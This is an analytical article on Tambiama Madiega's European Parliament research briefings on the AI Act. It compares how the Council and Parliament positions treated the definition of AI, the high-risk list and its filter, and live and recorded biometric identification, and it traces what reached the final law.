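# Tambiama Madiega's briefings on the Council and Parliament positions on the EU AI Act

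## The briefing, its author and its four editions

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, and the European Parliament both had to agree before it could become law, and each wanted a different text. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Tambiama Madiega, a policy analyst in Parliament's research service, wrote the service's briefing on the proposal and revised it three times as the law progressed. The second edition, of June 2023, was the first to describe both positions and is the only one of the four to cover them in any detail.

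### From proposal to law

Most EU legislation follows the "ordinary legislative procedure". The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. Parliament and the Council have equal power. Both can amend the proposal, and it passes only once they have approved the same text, so each first settles its own position. The Council's position is called a general approach. Parliament votes on a set of amendments, which become its negotiators' mandate. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in closed sessions called trilogues. The first trilogue on the AI Act was due on the evening of the day Parliament voted, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

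*Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023) describes the proposal that both institutions were amending, which sorted AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and low or minimal. The Commission wanted to ban unacceptable-risk systems, which included those that manipulate people through subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. High-risk systems could go on the market only if they met requirements such as those on risk management, training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. Some were safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as cars, lifts and medical devices. The rest were for use in eight areas listed in Annex III of the proposal, including education, employment, policing, border control and the courts. Providers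 of the Annex III systems would check their own compliance, except for biometric identification, which needed an outside assessor. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, would have to be transparent to the people who encountered them. Other systems would have no new obligations, though the Commission hoped their providers would sign up to voluntary codes. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

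### Parliament's research service and its analyst

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is Parliament's in-house research department. According to *About EPRS*, its mission is to give members, their staff and committees "independent, objective and authoritative analysis" of EU policy. It reports producing nearly 1,000 publications a year and undertakes to analyse every substantial legislative proposal at each stage of the procedure. Much of this analysis appears in the series "EU Legislation in Progress", in which an analyst writes a briefing on a proposal and updates it when the proposal reaches a new stage.

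Knowledge4Policy's *EPRS*, a page on a Commission website, describes EPRS as a way of increasing Parliament's capacity to scrutinise the Commission and other EU executive bodies. Parliament's own staff thus wrote the AI Act briefing, which covers a negotiation in which Parliament had a stake. Every edition ends with a disclaimer that the content is the "sole responsibility of its author(s)" and that "any opinions expressed herein should not be taken to represent an official position" of Parliament. The authoritative sources for what Parliament and the Council wanted are the texts they each adopted.

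Madiega is a lawyer by training. The OECD's *Tambiama Andre Madiega*, a biography supplied for a meeting of the organisation's parliamentary network, mentions a doctorate in law from the European University Institute in Florence and a specialism in digital topics: e-commerce, telecoms and internet regulation, and intellectual property. AI became a substantial part of this work. The related papers listed at the back of the fourth edition, Madiega (2024), *Artificial intelligence act*, include a 2021 study of facial recognition rules, written with Hendrik Mildebrath, and papers on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new systems), general-purpose AI, the watermarking of AI-generated content, and AI investment. By the June 2023 edition, Madiega had therefore already published separately on the subjects of two of the four disputes that matter most here, biometrics and general-purpose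 AI.

### Four editions under one number

All four editions have the same title and document number, PE 698.792, so a reader cannot tell from an undated footnote which edition is being cited. This matters because the contents changed a great deal between editions.

Neither Parliament nor the Council had an agreed position when the first edition came out in November 2021. Parliament had provisionally given the file to its Internal Market committee, with the Italian member Brando Benifei as rapporteur (the member who steers a text through Parliament). The Council was at an even earlier stage, and Madiega (2021), in *Artificial intelligence act*, could report only that governments broadly backed the aims of the proposal but had questions about the definition of an AI system, the scope of the law and the requirements for high-risk systems. Home affairs ministers feared that it would restrict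 the police too much. The longest part of the edition describes the Commission's draft, and about three more pages report what companies, campaigners and academics thought of the draft.

The June 2023 edition kept most of that material and added the two positions. The stakeholders and scholars whom Madiega cites at length were nearly all responding to the Commission proposal in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so their reactions are older than the positions the edition compares. Only a box headed "Policy debate latest issues" covers newer debates, with a few lines on matters such as copyright in training data, the auditing of large language models, the risk of over-regulating them, and calls for a pause in AI development. The edition is therefore a good source on objections to the Commission proposal but has little on reactions to the Council's or Parliament's position.

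Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and by March 2024 Parliament's two lead committees had endorsed it by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The third edition, unlike the first two, therefore focuses on the agreed text. In *Artificial intelligence act*, Madiega (2024) covers the Council's position in a single sentence that gives its date but not its content. For Parliament's position, Madiega gives the date, the vote count and the phrase "substantial amendments". In the several pages on the agreed text that follow, Madiega attributes only one provision to either institution, a test that lets some systems out of the high-risk class, which Parliament is said to have requested.

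The fourth edition, of September 2024, followed the Act's entry into force. Madiega now splits the account into "Negotiation phase" and "Final text". The first part has two short paragraphs, which mostly list dates: trilogues in June, July, September, October and December 2023, adoption by Parliament in March 2024 and by the Council in May, signature on 13 June, and publication on 12 July. It no longer gives the June 2023 vote count.

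Replacing each edition with the next made sense for members of Parliament, who in late 2024 needed to know the law and had little use for a superseded bargaining position, but it makes the law's history harder to trace. The official page for the briefing, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, now describes only the fourth edition. Similarly, Madiega's post on the EPRS blog, *Artificial intelligence act* (2021), is still dated 18 November 2021, but its text was updated on 2 September 2024. Copies of the June 2023 edition circulate on other organisations' websites, including that of the American Inns of Court, a lawyers' association. The Inns of Court copy has the EPRS imprint, the document number and the words "Second edition", and whole sentences from it recur in a later text by Madiega on Parliament's own site, so there is little reason to doubt that it is authentic.

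### Two companion papers

That later text is one of two shorter pieces Madiega wrote on the same subject. Each contains material that the briefing omits, so both help in judging it.

The earlier document, Madiega (2023), *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act*, is an "At a glance" note. Dunn (2016), in *European Parliament Research Service EPRS*, a librarian's guide, describes such notes as two pages long and meant to inform members before plenary sessions, and briefings as up to twelve pages long. Madiega wrote the note after the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees had approved their joint report, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, but before the full Parliament had voted. The note's official page on the European Parliament's website (2023) dates it 7 June, a week before the plenary. Madiega writes throughout of what "Parliament" wants, although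 the position was still a proposal to Parliament from the two committees.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Madiega then carried the note's six points over into the briefing almost word for word. All the bans in the briefing also appear in the official summary of the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The briefing keeps the requirement that organisations deploying high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights, but it drops the note's requirement that they consult the authorities and other interested parties when they do so.

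Parliament's vote on its position did not end its first reading. According to the minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the co-rapporteur Dragoş Tudorache immediately asked for the file to go back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions, and the members agreed. Parliament completed the first reading in March 2024, when it voted on the negotiated text.

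The second companion is an entry in the Legislative Train, Parliament's online tracker of pending laws. The October 2023 version, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), is signed by Madiega and dates the general approach to 6 December 2022. It lists nine points in the Council's position, while the briefing lists five. The extra points include a change to the high-risk classification, the exclusion of national security and defence, complaints by users and support for innovation. However, the entry omits the Council's additional exceptions for live biometric identification, which the briefing covers, so a reader needs both documents for Madiega's full account of the Council's position.

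Maria Niestadt of the same service has since taken over the entry, and the current version is the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. It still gives the Council and Parliament positions, but more briefly, so it is a handier official summary of the dispute than the briefing's final edition.

### Two lists and one baseline

The June 2023 edition covers the Council and Parliament positions near the end, under the heading "Legislative process". The Council's position comes first, in five bullets totalling about a hundred words. Parliament's follows in six headed paragraphs totalling more than five hundred. Madiega compares each position with the Commission proposal but never with the other. The edition has no passage on where the two institutions disagree, although the trilogues were about to settle those disagreements.

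Setting the lists side by side takes some work, because they do not have the same headings. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Narrows it | Aligns it with the OECD's and defines two further terms |
| Banned uses | Extends the social scoring ban to private actors; adds exceptions for live biometric identification | Restricts biometric identification further and adds several other bans |
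| High-risk systems | No entry | Adds a "significant risk" condition, new uses and an impact assessment |
| General-purpose AI | Adds provisions, with requirements to come in implementing acts | Sets layered duties, including some for foundation models |
| Governance | Simplifies compliance and strengthens the AI Board | Creates an AI Office; gives national authorities more powers and citizens more rights |
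| Research and innovation | No entry | Exempts most research and open-source components |

The positions on biometrics are easy to compare, because one institution loosened the Commission's rule and the other tightened it. The definitions of AI are harder. One is "narrower than the Commission's" and the other is "aligned with the OECD's" (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries), so readers can't tell which would cover more software. Comparing the positions on governance takes some background knowledge. The Commission proposed the AI Board, a committee of national representatives and the Commission, while Parliament proposed the AI Office, a new EU body that could coordinate investigations across borders. These were rival proposals for who should coordinate the system at EU level, but the lists present them as two unrelated items.

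The empty cells are the most misleading part, because they suggest that only Parliament wanted to change the Commission's high-risk rules. Madiega's Legislative Train entry lists a Council amendment on the same subject. The omission is not strictly an error, because the briefing introduces the Council's bullets with "inter alia" (among other things). But it gives a skewed view of one of the central disputes, and a member who read only the briefing could not have noticed.

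The Parliament half is longer than the Council half for innocent reasons. The briefing's readers worked for Parliament, which had just voted on a large set of amendments that its negotiators now had to defend. Madiega had also already written the Parliament half for the plenary note, which covers the Council's position in one sentence.

Madiega makes one plain mistake, in the overview box on the first page, which says the Council agreed its "general position" in December 2021. The body of the same edition correctly dates the "common position" to December 2022, and both phrases refer to the general approach. The earlier date is very unlikely to be right because, according to the first edition, the governments had only begun to look for agreement in November 2021. Anyone relying on the overview would think the Council had settled its view a year before ChatGPT appeared, when it did so six days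 after. The current Legislative Train entry, written by Niestadt for the European Parliament, has a similar error. It dates the final vote on the Act, 523 to 46 with 49 abstentions, to March 2023, then a few lines later gives the correct date of March 2024.

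## The definition of AI and the high-risk list

The AI Act covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system. The maker of any other program has no duties under the Act, even if employers use the program to help decide whom to hire. Most programs that meet the definition carry light duties or none, unless they also count as high-risk. The Council and Parliament each rewrote both the definition and the high-risk rules.

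### Three definitions

The Commission proposal defined an AI system as software that is developed with at least one of the techniques in Annex I and can generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that humans have defined. Annex I had three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, a group that included Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. Developers could check their techniques against this list, and the Commission could add to it as technology changed without going through the full legislative procedure.

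Academics disagreed about whether this definition was too narrow or too broad. Madiega reports that the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and others feared it would miss harmful systems. They wanted the law to cover every computational system used in a high-risk field, whether or not it counted as AI. Martin Ebers and other members of the Robotics and AI Law Society thought the definition was too broad and expected it to lead to over-regulation. They asked for exemptions for research and open-source software. An industry group, the Big Data Value Association, complained that the definition would cover even the simplest algorithms for search, sorting and routing.

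These criticisms can be reconciled. A simple points formula that ranks benefit claimants can do far more damage than an advanced neural network that sorts holiday photos. Smuha and others concluded that the field of use should matter more than the technique. Ebers and others worried about the burden of bringing ordinary software under the law. That burden is much lighter if the high-risk rules pick out the right systems, so the disputes over the definition and the high-risk list depended on each other.

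The Council kept the first two groups of techniques and dropped the third. It explained in a press release, *Council of EU* (2022), that the law needed clear criteria for telling AI from simpler software. Madiega describes the change in the same terms, which make the narrowing sound larger than it was. The full text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), deletes Annex I and explains the two remaining groups in recitals, the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble, which guide its interpretation. The recital on machine learning lists logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods as examples, so the Council's text still covered much of the third group as machine learning.

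Two other changes narrowed the definition more. The system had to infer how to achieve its objectives, and a recital excluded any system that only carries out "rules defined solely by natural persons". A payroll program that applies fixed tax rules would fall outside the definition. The Council kept expert systems in, but the boundary is less clear for them because human experts usually write their rules too. Unlike the payroll program, an expert system has an inference engine, which draws new conclusions from the rules.

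Parliament also deleted Annex I, but named no techniques in its definition. Its amendments define an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with varying levels of autonomy and can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments (European Parliament, 2024). In the recital, Parliament argues that a definition close to the work of international organisations would bring legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance, and could accommodate rapid changes in the technology. A list of techniques would need an update whenever developers adopted a new one.

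Madiega accurately reports that Parliament aligned its definition of AI with the OECD's, but this does little to distinguish it from the Commission's. Earlier in the same edition, Madiega describes the Commission's definition as largely based on the OECD's too. Both the OECD's 2019 definition and the Commission's referred to "human-defined objectives". Parliament used "explicit or implicit objectives", wording the OECD adopted only in November 2023, five months after Parliament's vote.

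Judging by the articles alone, Parliament's definition covers more software than the Council's, because it requires neither a particular technique nor inference. The recitals narrow the difference. Like the Council, Parliament wanted to distinguish AI from simpler software and programming approaches, and it used almost the same words. But it also warned that simpler techniques such as decision trees could leave legal gaps, especially when combined with machine learning. Parliament's definition possibly covered a hand-written decision tree, which the Council's probably excluded.

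Neither institution took up the proposal from Smuha and others to cover all software in high-risk fields. Ebers and others had more success, since both institutions exempted research and Parliament also exempted most open-source components. Both institutions also dropped the word "software", which some commentators had criticised for leaving out future forms of AI. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the three texts side by side, though a fourth column of possible compromises is machine-generated.

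### What counts as high-risk

The Commission proposal classified every use listed in Annex III as high-risk, whatever risk the individual system posed. The annex lists only certain uses within each area. In employment, for example, it covers hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and the monitoring of workers, so a chatbot that tells staff when the canteen opens would not be high-risk.

Automatic classification is predictable because providers, inspectors and the people affected can all read the same list. But it treats a harmless tool and a dangerous one alike if they have the same listed use. Among the groups Madiega cites, the European Enterprises Alliance asked for a definition of high risk based on measurable harm, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch wanted every operator to assess its system's risk case by case.

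Parliament kept the list but added the condition that a system in Annex III would be high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It defined significance by the combined severity, intensity, probability and duration of the effects, and by whether they could fall on one person, many people or a particular group. A severe but unlikely harm to one person could qualify, as could a mild harm that was likely to affect a whole group for a long time.

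A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the national supervisory authority, or the proposed AI Office if the system was for use in two or more member states. The notice could be a single page. The provider could start selling the system at once, but the authority would have three months to object. A provider that misclassified its system and put it on the market before that deadline would face a fine.

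Madiega reports the "significant risk" condition but leaves out this procedure, which is a serious omission. The same edition reports that Ebers and others think providers should not be left to decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly worried that self-assessment would let providers declare most high-risk systems compliant more or less as they liked. Parliament's condition looks like a large new loophole of this kind without the procedure, which would at least let an authority know which providers had used the exemption.

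The edition is also imprecise about when environmental harm counts. Madiega writes that systems that risk harming health, safety, fundamental rights or the environment would fall within the high-risk areas. In Parliament's article on classification, environmental harm counts only for the Annex III area of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. The risk of harm is also a further condition for systems whose use is already on the list, and does not itself bring a system into an area.

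Parliament lengthened the list as well. Madiega mentions two additions: systems for influencing how people vote, and the recommender systems that choose which users' posts to show on very large social media platforms. The voting entry excludes tools that only help a campaign with its logistics and that voters never encounter directly. Parliament's other additions included systems that watch for cheating in exams, sort emergency calls, or forecast migration. Biometric systems, which have their own high-risk entry, raised separate questions because Parliament wanted to ban some of them.

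Parliament also wanted organisations that deploy high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The provider checks the product in general, whereas this assessment would cover its effects where it is used. A system for allocating school places could work well in one city but disadvantage a minority in another, and the school authority is better able than the software company to find out.

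The Council also changed the high-risk list. According to its cover note to ministers, it removed the detection of deepfakes by police, crime analytics (searching large datasets for hidden patterns about people) and checks on the authenticity of travel documents. It added critical digital infrastructure, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Small insurers that built a system for their own use were exempt.

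A comparison with Parliament's list shows a good deal of agreement:

| Use | Council | Parliament | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police detection of deepfakes | Removed | Removed | Not listed |
| Crime analytics | Removed | Kept | Not listed |
| Checks on travel documents | Removed | Kept | Not listed |
| Critical digital infrastructure | Added | Added | Listed |
| Life and health insurance | Added | Added | Listed |
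| Influencing voters | Not listed | Added | Listed |
| Recommender systems of very large social media platforms | Not listed | Added | Not listed |

All five of the Council's changes became law, and Parliament had wanted much the same on three of them. Removing a use from the list frees providers and users from the high-risk requirements, so the Council's removals mostly gave police and border authorities more freedom. Madiega singles out two additions as Parliament's, of which only the one on voters became law.

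### Who asked for the filter?

The Council of the European Union adopted a filter to spare harmless systems on the list six months before Parliament did. Under the Council's text, a system in Annex III is high-risk unless its output is "purely accessory" to the relevant action or decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. A recital gives translation for information and document management as examples of accessory uses. Profiles of individual people would not normally count as accessory. The Commission would have a year from the law's entry into force to specify the details in binding rules.

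The June 2023 edition omits this change. Madiega's Legislative Train entry calls it a "horizontal layer", a phrase that also appears in the Council of the EU's press release.

Both institutions agreed that Annex III caught too many systems, but they disagreed about the test and about supervision. The Council asked how much a system's output mattered to a decision, while Parliament asked how much harm the system could do. The Council's test is easier to apply, but it doesn't exempt a system that is central to a decision with minor consequences. Parliament's test could exempt such a system, but it requires a harder judgement about harm, which is a good reason for an authority to review it. The Council's classification article imposes no duty to notify anyone.

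The fourth edition of the briefing, like the third, credits the final Act's filter to Parliament alone: Madiega writes that it was "enshrined at the Parliament's request". This is at best half right. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a system in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

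- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The final rule uses Parliament's wording, "significant risk of harm", but follows the Council's structure, in which a listed system is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exemption. Its focus on how a system influences decisions is also closer to the Council's "accessory" test, and its provision on profiling is a stricter version of the Council's recital. Instead of Parliament's three-month review, the final rule requires providers to document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Parliament may have pressed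 for particular parts of the filter during the trilogues, but the two adopted positions do not justify giving it sole credit.

### Two recruitment tools

Suppose a company sells two products to employers. One ranks job applicants by how well they suit a vacancy, and the other only converts CVs to a common format so that recruiters can read them more easily. Both use machine learning, so both are AI systems under all four texts. If the converter only followed fixed rules that a programmer had written, the Council's text and the final Act would not cover it.

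Under the Commission proposal, the ranking tool is high-risk because Annex III covers systems for recruitment, "notably" for screening applications and evaluating candidates. The converter does neither, but "notably" leaves the list of examples open. Since an employer uses the converter for recruitment, a cautious company would have to treat it as high-risk too, and the proposal has no exemption for it.

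The Council's text keeps the ranking tool in the high-risk class, since a ranking is hardly accessory to choosing whom to interview. The converter is close to the recital's example of document management, so it would probably be exempt, and the company would not have to notify an authority of this conclusion.

Under Parliament's text, the company could argue that even the ranking tool poses no significant risk. That argument would be unlikely to succeed, because Parliament warns in its recital on employment that such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and perpetuate discrimination. For the converter, the company would submit its short notice and could begin selling, but it would risk a fine if the authority disagreed.

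The final Act treats the ranking tool as high-risk, and the tool cannot be exempted if it profiles applicants, as most would. The converter can qualify for the exemption as a narrow procedural task. A recital gives nearly the same example, a system that turns unstructured data into structured data. The company must record why it considers the converter exempt and register the product. If it later adds a score for each applicant's suitability, the converter becomes a second ranking tool and loses the exemption.

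The texts agree about the ranking tool and differ only over the converter. The filter still matters, because a converter can also do harm. If it regularly drops foreign qualifications from CVs, some applicants will lose interviews even though the software never ranked anyone. The Act relies mainly on the provider to notice this before claiming the exemption.

### The rules now

The final definition combines the two positions. It follows the OECD's revised wording, as Madiega notes in the fourth edition, and so has the form that Parliament wanted. An AI system is machine-based, operates with varying autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The definition again lists content as a separate output, whereas Parliament had treated it as a kind of prediction. The Council's influence is clearer in the recital, which names machine learning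 and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that enable inference. The recital also excludes systems based on rules defined solely by humans, in nearly the same words as the Council's 2022 text.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, divide it into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and influence on the environment. Adaptiveness is optional, because the Act says only that a system "may" adapt. Inference is the main element that separates AI from other software. The guidelines exclude four kinds of system: basic data processing, classical heuristics, simple prediction (such as using a historical average as a forecast) and some systems that only speed up mathematical optimisation. These exclusions partly address the complaint about simple algorithms. But the guidelines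 also reject any automatic or exhaustive list, so developers of borderline software still have to judge each case.

The Act kept the fundamental rights impact assessment but narrowed it considerably. It applies mainly to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys the ranking tool would have had to carry out an assessment under Parliament's mandate, but does not have to under the Act. In the fourth edition, Madiega wrongly lists the assessment among providers' obligations. The Act imposes it on deployers, as did Parliament's proposal, which the June 2023 edition reported correctly.

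The fourth edition's dates for the high-risk rules are also out of date. The Act originally set August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Commission wanted the rules to start once standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline if they were not. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, and the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had also proposed to abolish the duty to register systems that use the filter, but Parliament and the Council kept it.

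## Biometric identification and other banned uses

The Commission's most disputed proposed ban was on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Unlocking a phone with one's own face does not count as remote identification. The identification is real-time if the system compares faces as the cameras film them, and ex-post if it searches recordings later.

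### Three exceptions and the Council's additions

The Commission proposed to stop police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible places, such as streets, stations and shops, except for three purposes:

- a targeted search for potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
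- finding, identifying or prosecuting a person suspected of an offence on the list for the European Arrest Warrant.

An endnote in the June 2023 edition lists all three exceptions but omits a condition on the last, that the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. That exception was still wide, because the arrest warrant list has 32 offences, including fraud and forgery as well as murder and terrorism. Police would need authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority, in advance except in emergencies. They could use the exceptions only if their country had passed a law allowing it. Identification after the event, and live identification by anyone other than the police, would be legal but classed as high-risk.

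Madiega reports that the Council wanted to "add cases" in which police could use live identification. That wording is accurate, and more candid than the Council's cover note to ministers, which calls the same changes a clarification. The Council dropped the word "imminent" from the second exception and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure. Police could then have scanned faces around a power station because of a threat that might be weeks away. The Council also extended the third exception to other offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years, which left each government to choose many of the crimes that would justify a live search.

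The briefing omits one Council change that tightened the rules instead of loosening them. In an emergency, the Commission would have let police start a search without authorisation and apply for it during or after the search. The Council required them to apply during the search and to stop at once if authorisation was refused.

The briefing's other point about the Council's bans concerns social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personality. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. As Madiega writes, the Council extended the ban from public authorities to private actors. Parliament did the same in its own amendments, but the briefing attributes the change only to the Council. Neither institution meant to ban ordinary credit checks, and a recital in the Council's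 text protects lawful evaluations for a specific purpose.

### Parliament's ban

Parliament wanted to ban live biometric identification in publicly accessible places, whether by the police or anyone else. It also wanted to ban the use of recorded footage from those places to identify people, unless the police were investigating a serious crime that had already happened and a judge had given permission.

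Madiega conveys the gist of the ban but not the exact rule. The briefing omits that the ban applied only to publicly accessible places, and its wording of the exception is confusing: "except in cases of severe crime and pre-judicial authorisation for ex-post use". A reader could easily think that severe crime would justify live identification too. "Pre-judicial authorisation" is more misleading, because it suggests permission given before a case reaches a judge, or without one, when Parliament meant that a judge had to approve the search beforehand. Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, a summary for criminal lawyers, is clearer: "only after judicial authorization". Madiega's phrase comes from the amendments that the European Parliament adopted.

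The term "severe crime" is also looser than the original wording. The amendments refer to Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lists terrorism, human trafficking, drug and arms trafficking, corruption, organised crime and a few other offences, but not murder.

When Parliament voted on its position, its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, proposed exceptions to the ban on live identification for cases such as missing people and terrorist attacks. The plenary rejected them, so Parliament's negotiators entered the trilogues with a mandate that allowed no live use. The briefing does not mention the proposal, which showed that the group was closer to the Council's position than the mandate was.

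### Police powers and anonymity in public

In the first edition, Madiega reported the home affairs ministers' worry about policing. The June 2023 edition omits it but keeps the opposing call from the EU's data protection bodies for a general ban, so its readers learn that the Council wanted more exceptions but not why.

The best argument for the ministers' view is that live identification can help police act in time. If someone abducts a child, a match on a live camera may lead police to the child, while a match in yesterday's footage shows only where the child was. Live systems can also find wanted people whom officers would walk past. Hansard's *Facial Recognition* (2024), the record of a British parliamentary debate, reports that 25 deployments in Essex led to 26 arrests. These figures are some evidence that the technology works, but they do not show how many faces the cameras scanned,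 how many matches were wrong, or how many of the suspects police would have caught anyway.

The two data protection bodies were the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. In June 2021 they jointly called for a ban on any use of AI, by police or anyone else, to automatically recognise faces, gait, voice and other human signals in publicly accessible places. They argued that a system has to process the data of a huge number of people to find a few, and that people would lose the expectation of being anonymous in public. They also doubted that live identification was always more intrusive than identification from recordings. Someone who searches recordings of a protest can learn who attended, and people who expect this may stay at home.

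Requiring a judge's authorisation only partly addresses this objection, because the judge can limit whom the police look for but the cameras still scan everyone who passes. The Council accepted in a recital that live identification could "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling, but it thought that some public interests outweighed this. Parliament sided with the data protection bodies on live use but, unlike them, it accepted that a serious crime could justify searching recordings.

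### Parliament's other bans

Parliament also wanted four bans that neither the Commission proposal nor the Council's text included. The data protection bodies had already asked for two of them, the bans on sorting people by sensitive traits and on most emotion recognition.

| Practice | Parliament's mandate | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Banned, with an exception for approved therapy | Banned for inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation |
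| Predictive policing | Banned if based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour | Banned for individuals if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases | Banned | Banned |

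Madiega lists all four, whereas Pingen omits predictive policing. The briefing describes scraping slightly inaccurately, as the collection of "biometric data from social media or CCTV footage". Parliament's ban covered facial images from anywhere on the internet. Under the briefing's wording, a company could still have taken photographs from news sites or employers' staff pages.

The case against emotion recognition was partly scientific. People express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, so a system may mistake a nervous traveller for a liar. Employees and pupils also have little freedom to refuse. The scientific objection applies equally at borders and in offices, but the negotiators kept the ban only for workplaces and education. Police and border authorities may still use emotion recognition, which is classed as high-risk.

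Police can also continue much of their predictive policing. The word "solely" in the final Act allows a risk score to support an officer's assessment if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Only the ban on scraping changed little in the negotiations. Police had the least to lose from it because it stops companies from building a certain kind of database but not police from searching their own.

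### A suspect on camera

Two days after a fatal stabbing at a railway station, police have a suspect's name and photograph. They look for the suspect first on live cameras across the city, then in the station's footage from the day of the attack.

Under the Commission proposal, police could use live biometric identification to search for a murder suspect if national law allowed it and a court or independent authority approved, because murder is on the European arrest warrant list and carries a long enough sentence. They could search recorded footage without any authorisation under the Act, but the system would have to meet the high-risk requirements, and two people would have to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The same would be true under the Council's text, except that national law could waive the check by two people.

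Under Parliament's mandate, the live search is illegal even if a judge approves it. The search of the footage is probably illegal too. Murder is not on the treaty's list, so a judge could approve that search only if the killing was connected to a listed crime, such as terrorism or organised crime. Members may not have intended this result, and readers would be unlikely to guess it from the briefing's phrase "severe crime".

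The final Act allows the police to use biometric identification both live and on recorded footage. For a live search, they need a national law that permits it and authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. They must also have assessed the effects on fundamental rights and registered the system. To search recorded footage, they need authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, and it can come from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can search footage in connection with any criminal offence, not only a serious one.

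If the police have no suspect, however, they would not need authorisation to run the attacker's face from the footage against a database to get a name, because the Act exempts the first identification of a potential suspect. Identifying an unknown suspect is likely to be one of the most common reasons for searching footage, so the exemption removes a good part of the safeguard that Parliament wanted.

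### What the Act bans now

Parliament lost its complete ban on live identification, but the negotiators also undid most of the Council's additions. A threat to life must again be imminent, and a threat to critical infrastructure is no longer a separate ground for using the technology. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, but no longer for victims of crime in general. Suspects must be wanted for one of 16 kinds of offence listed in the Act that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. According to Hansard, the Conservative MP John Whittingdale told the British debate that the EU's controls were so strong that "it almost goes too far".

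The ban on live biometric identification applies only to police and those acting for them. Parliament wanted a ban that would also have covered others, such as a shop that identifies its customers live. Such a shop is instead subject to the high-risk rules and to data protection law, which usually forbids the practice.

The main limits on searching recordings are that the search must be targeted and must relate to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. Under a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 95*, police should also use a "closed data set of legally acquired video footage". These rules are not yet in force for police because they belong to the high-risk chapter, and the digital omnibus postponed that chapter's obligations for Annex III systems to December 2027. Until then, national law and the EU's data protection rules for police govern these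 searches.

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker is concerned that supervision of biometric identification will be uneven across the member states. Under the Act, each country decides whether to allow live identification and which authority approves it, so an authority in one country may refuse what another routinely grants. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Budapest Pride. Attendance was a petty offence, far below the Act's threshold for live searches, so the legality of the practice under the ban depends largely on whether the matching counts as real-time.

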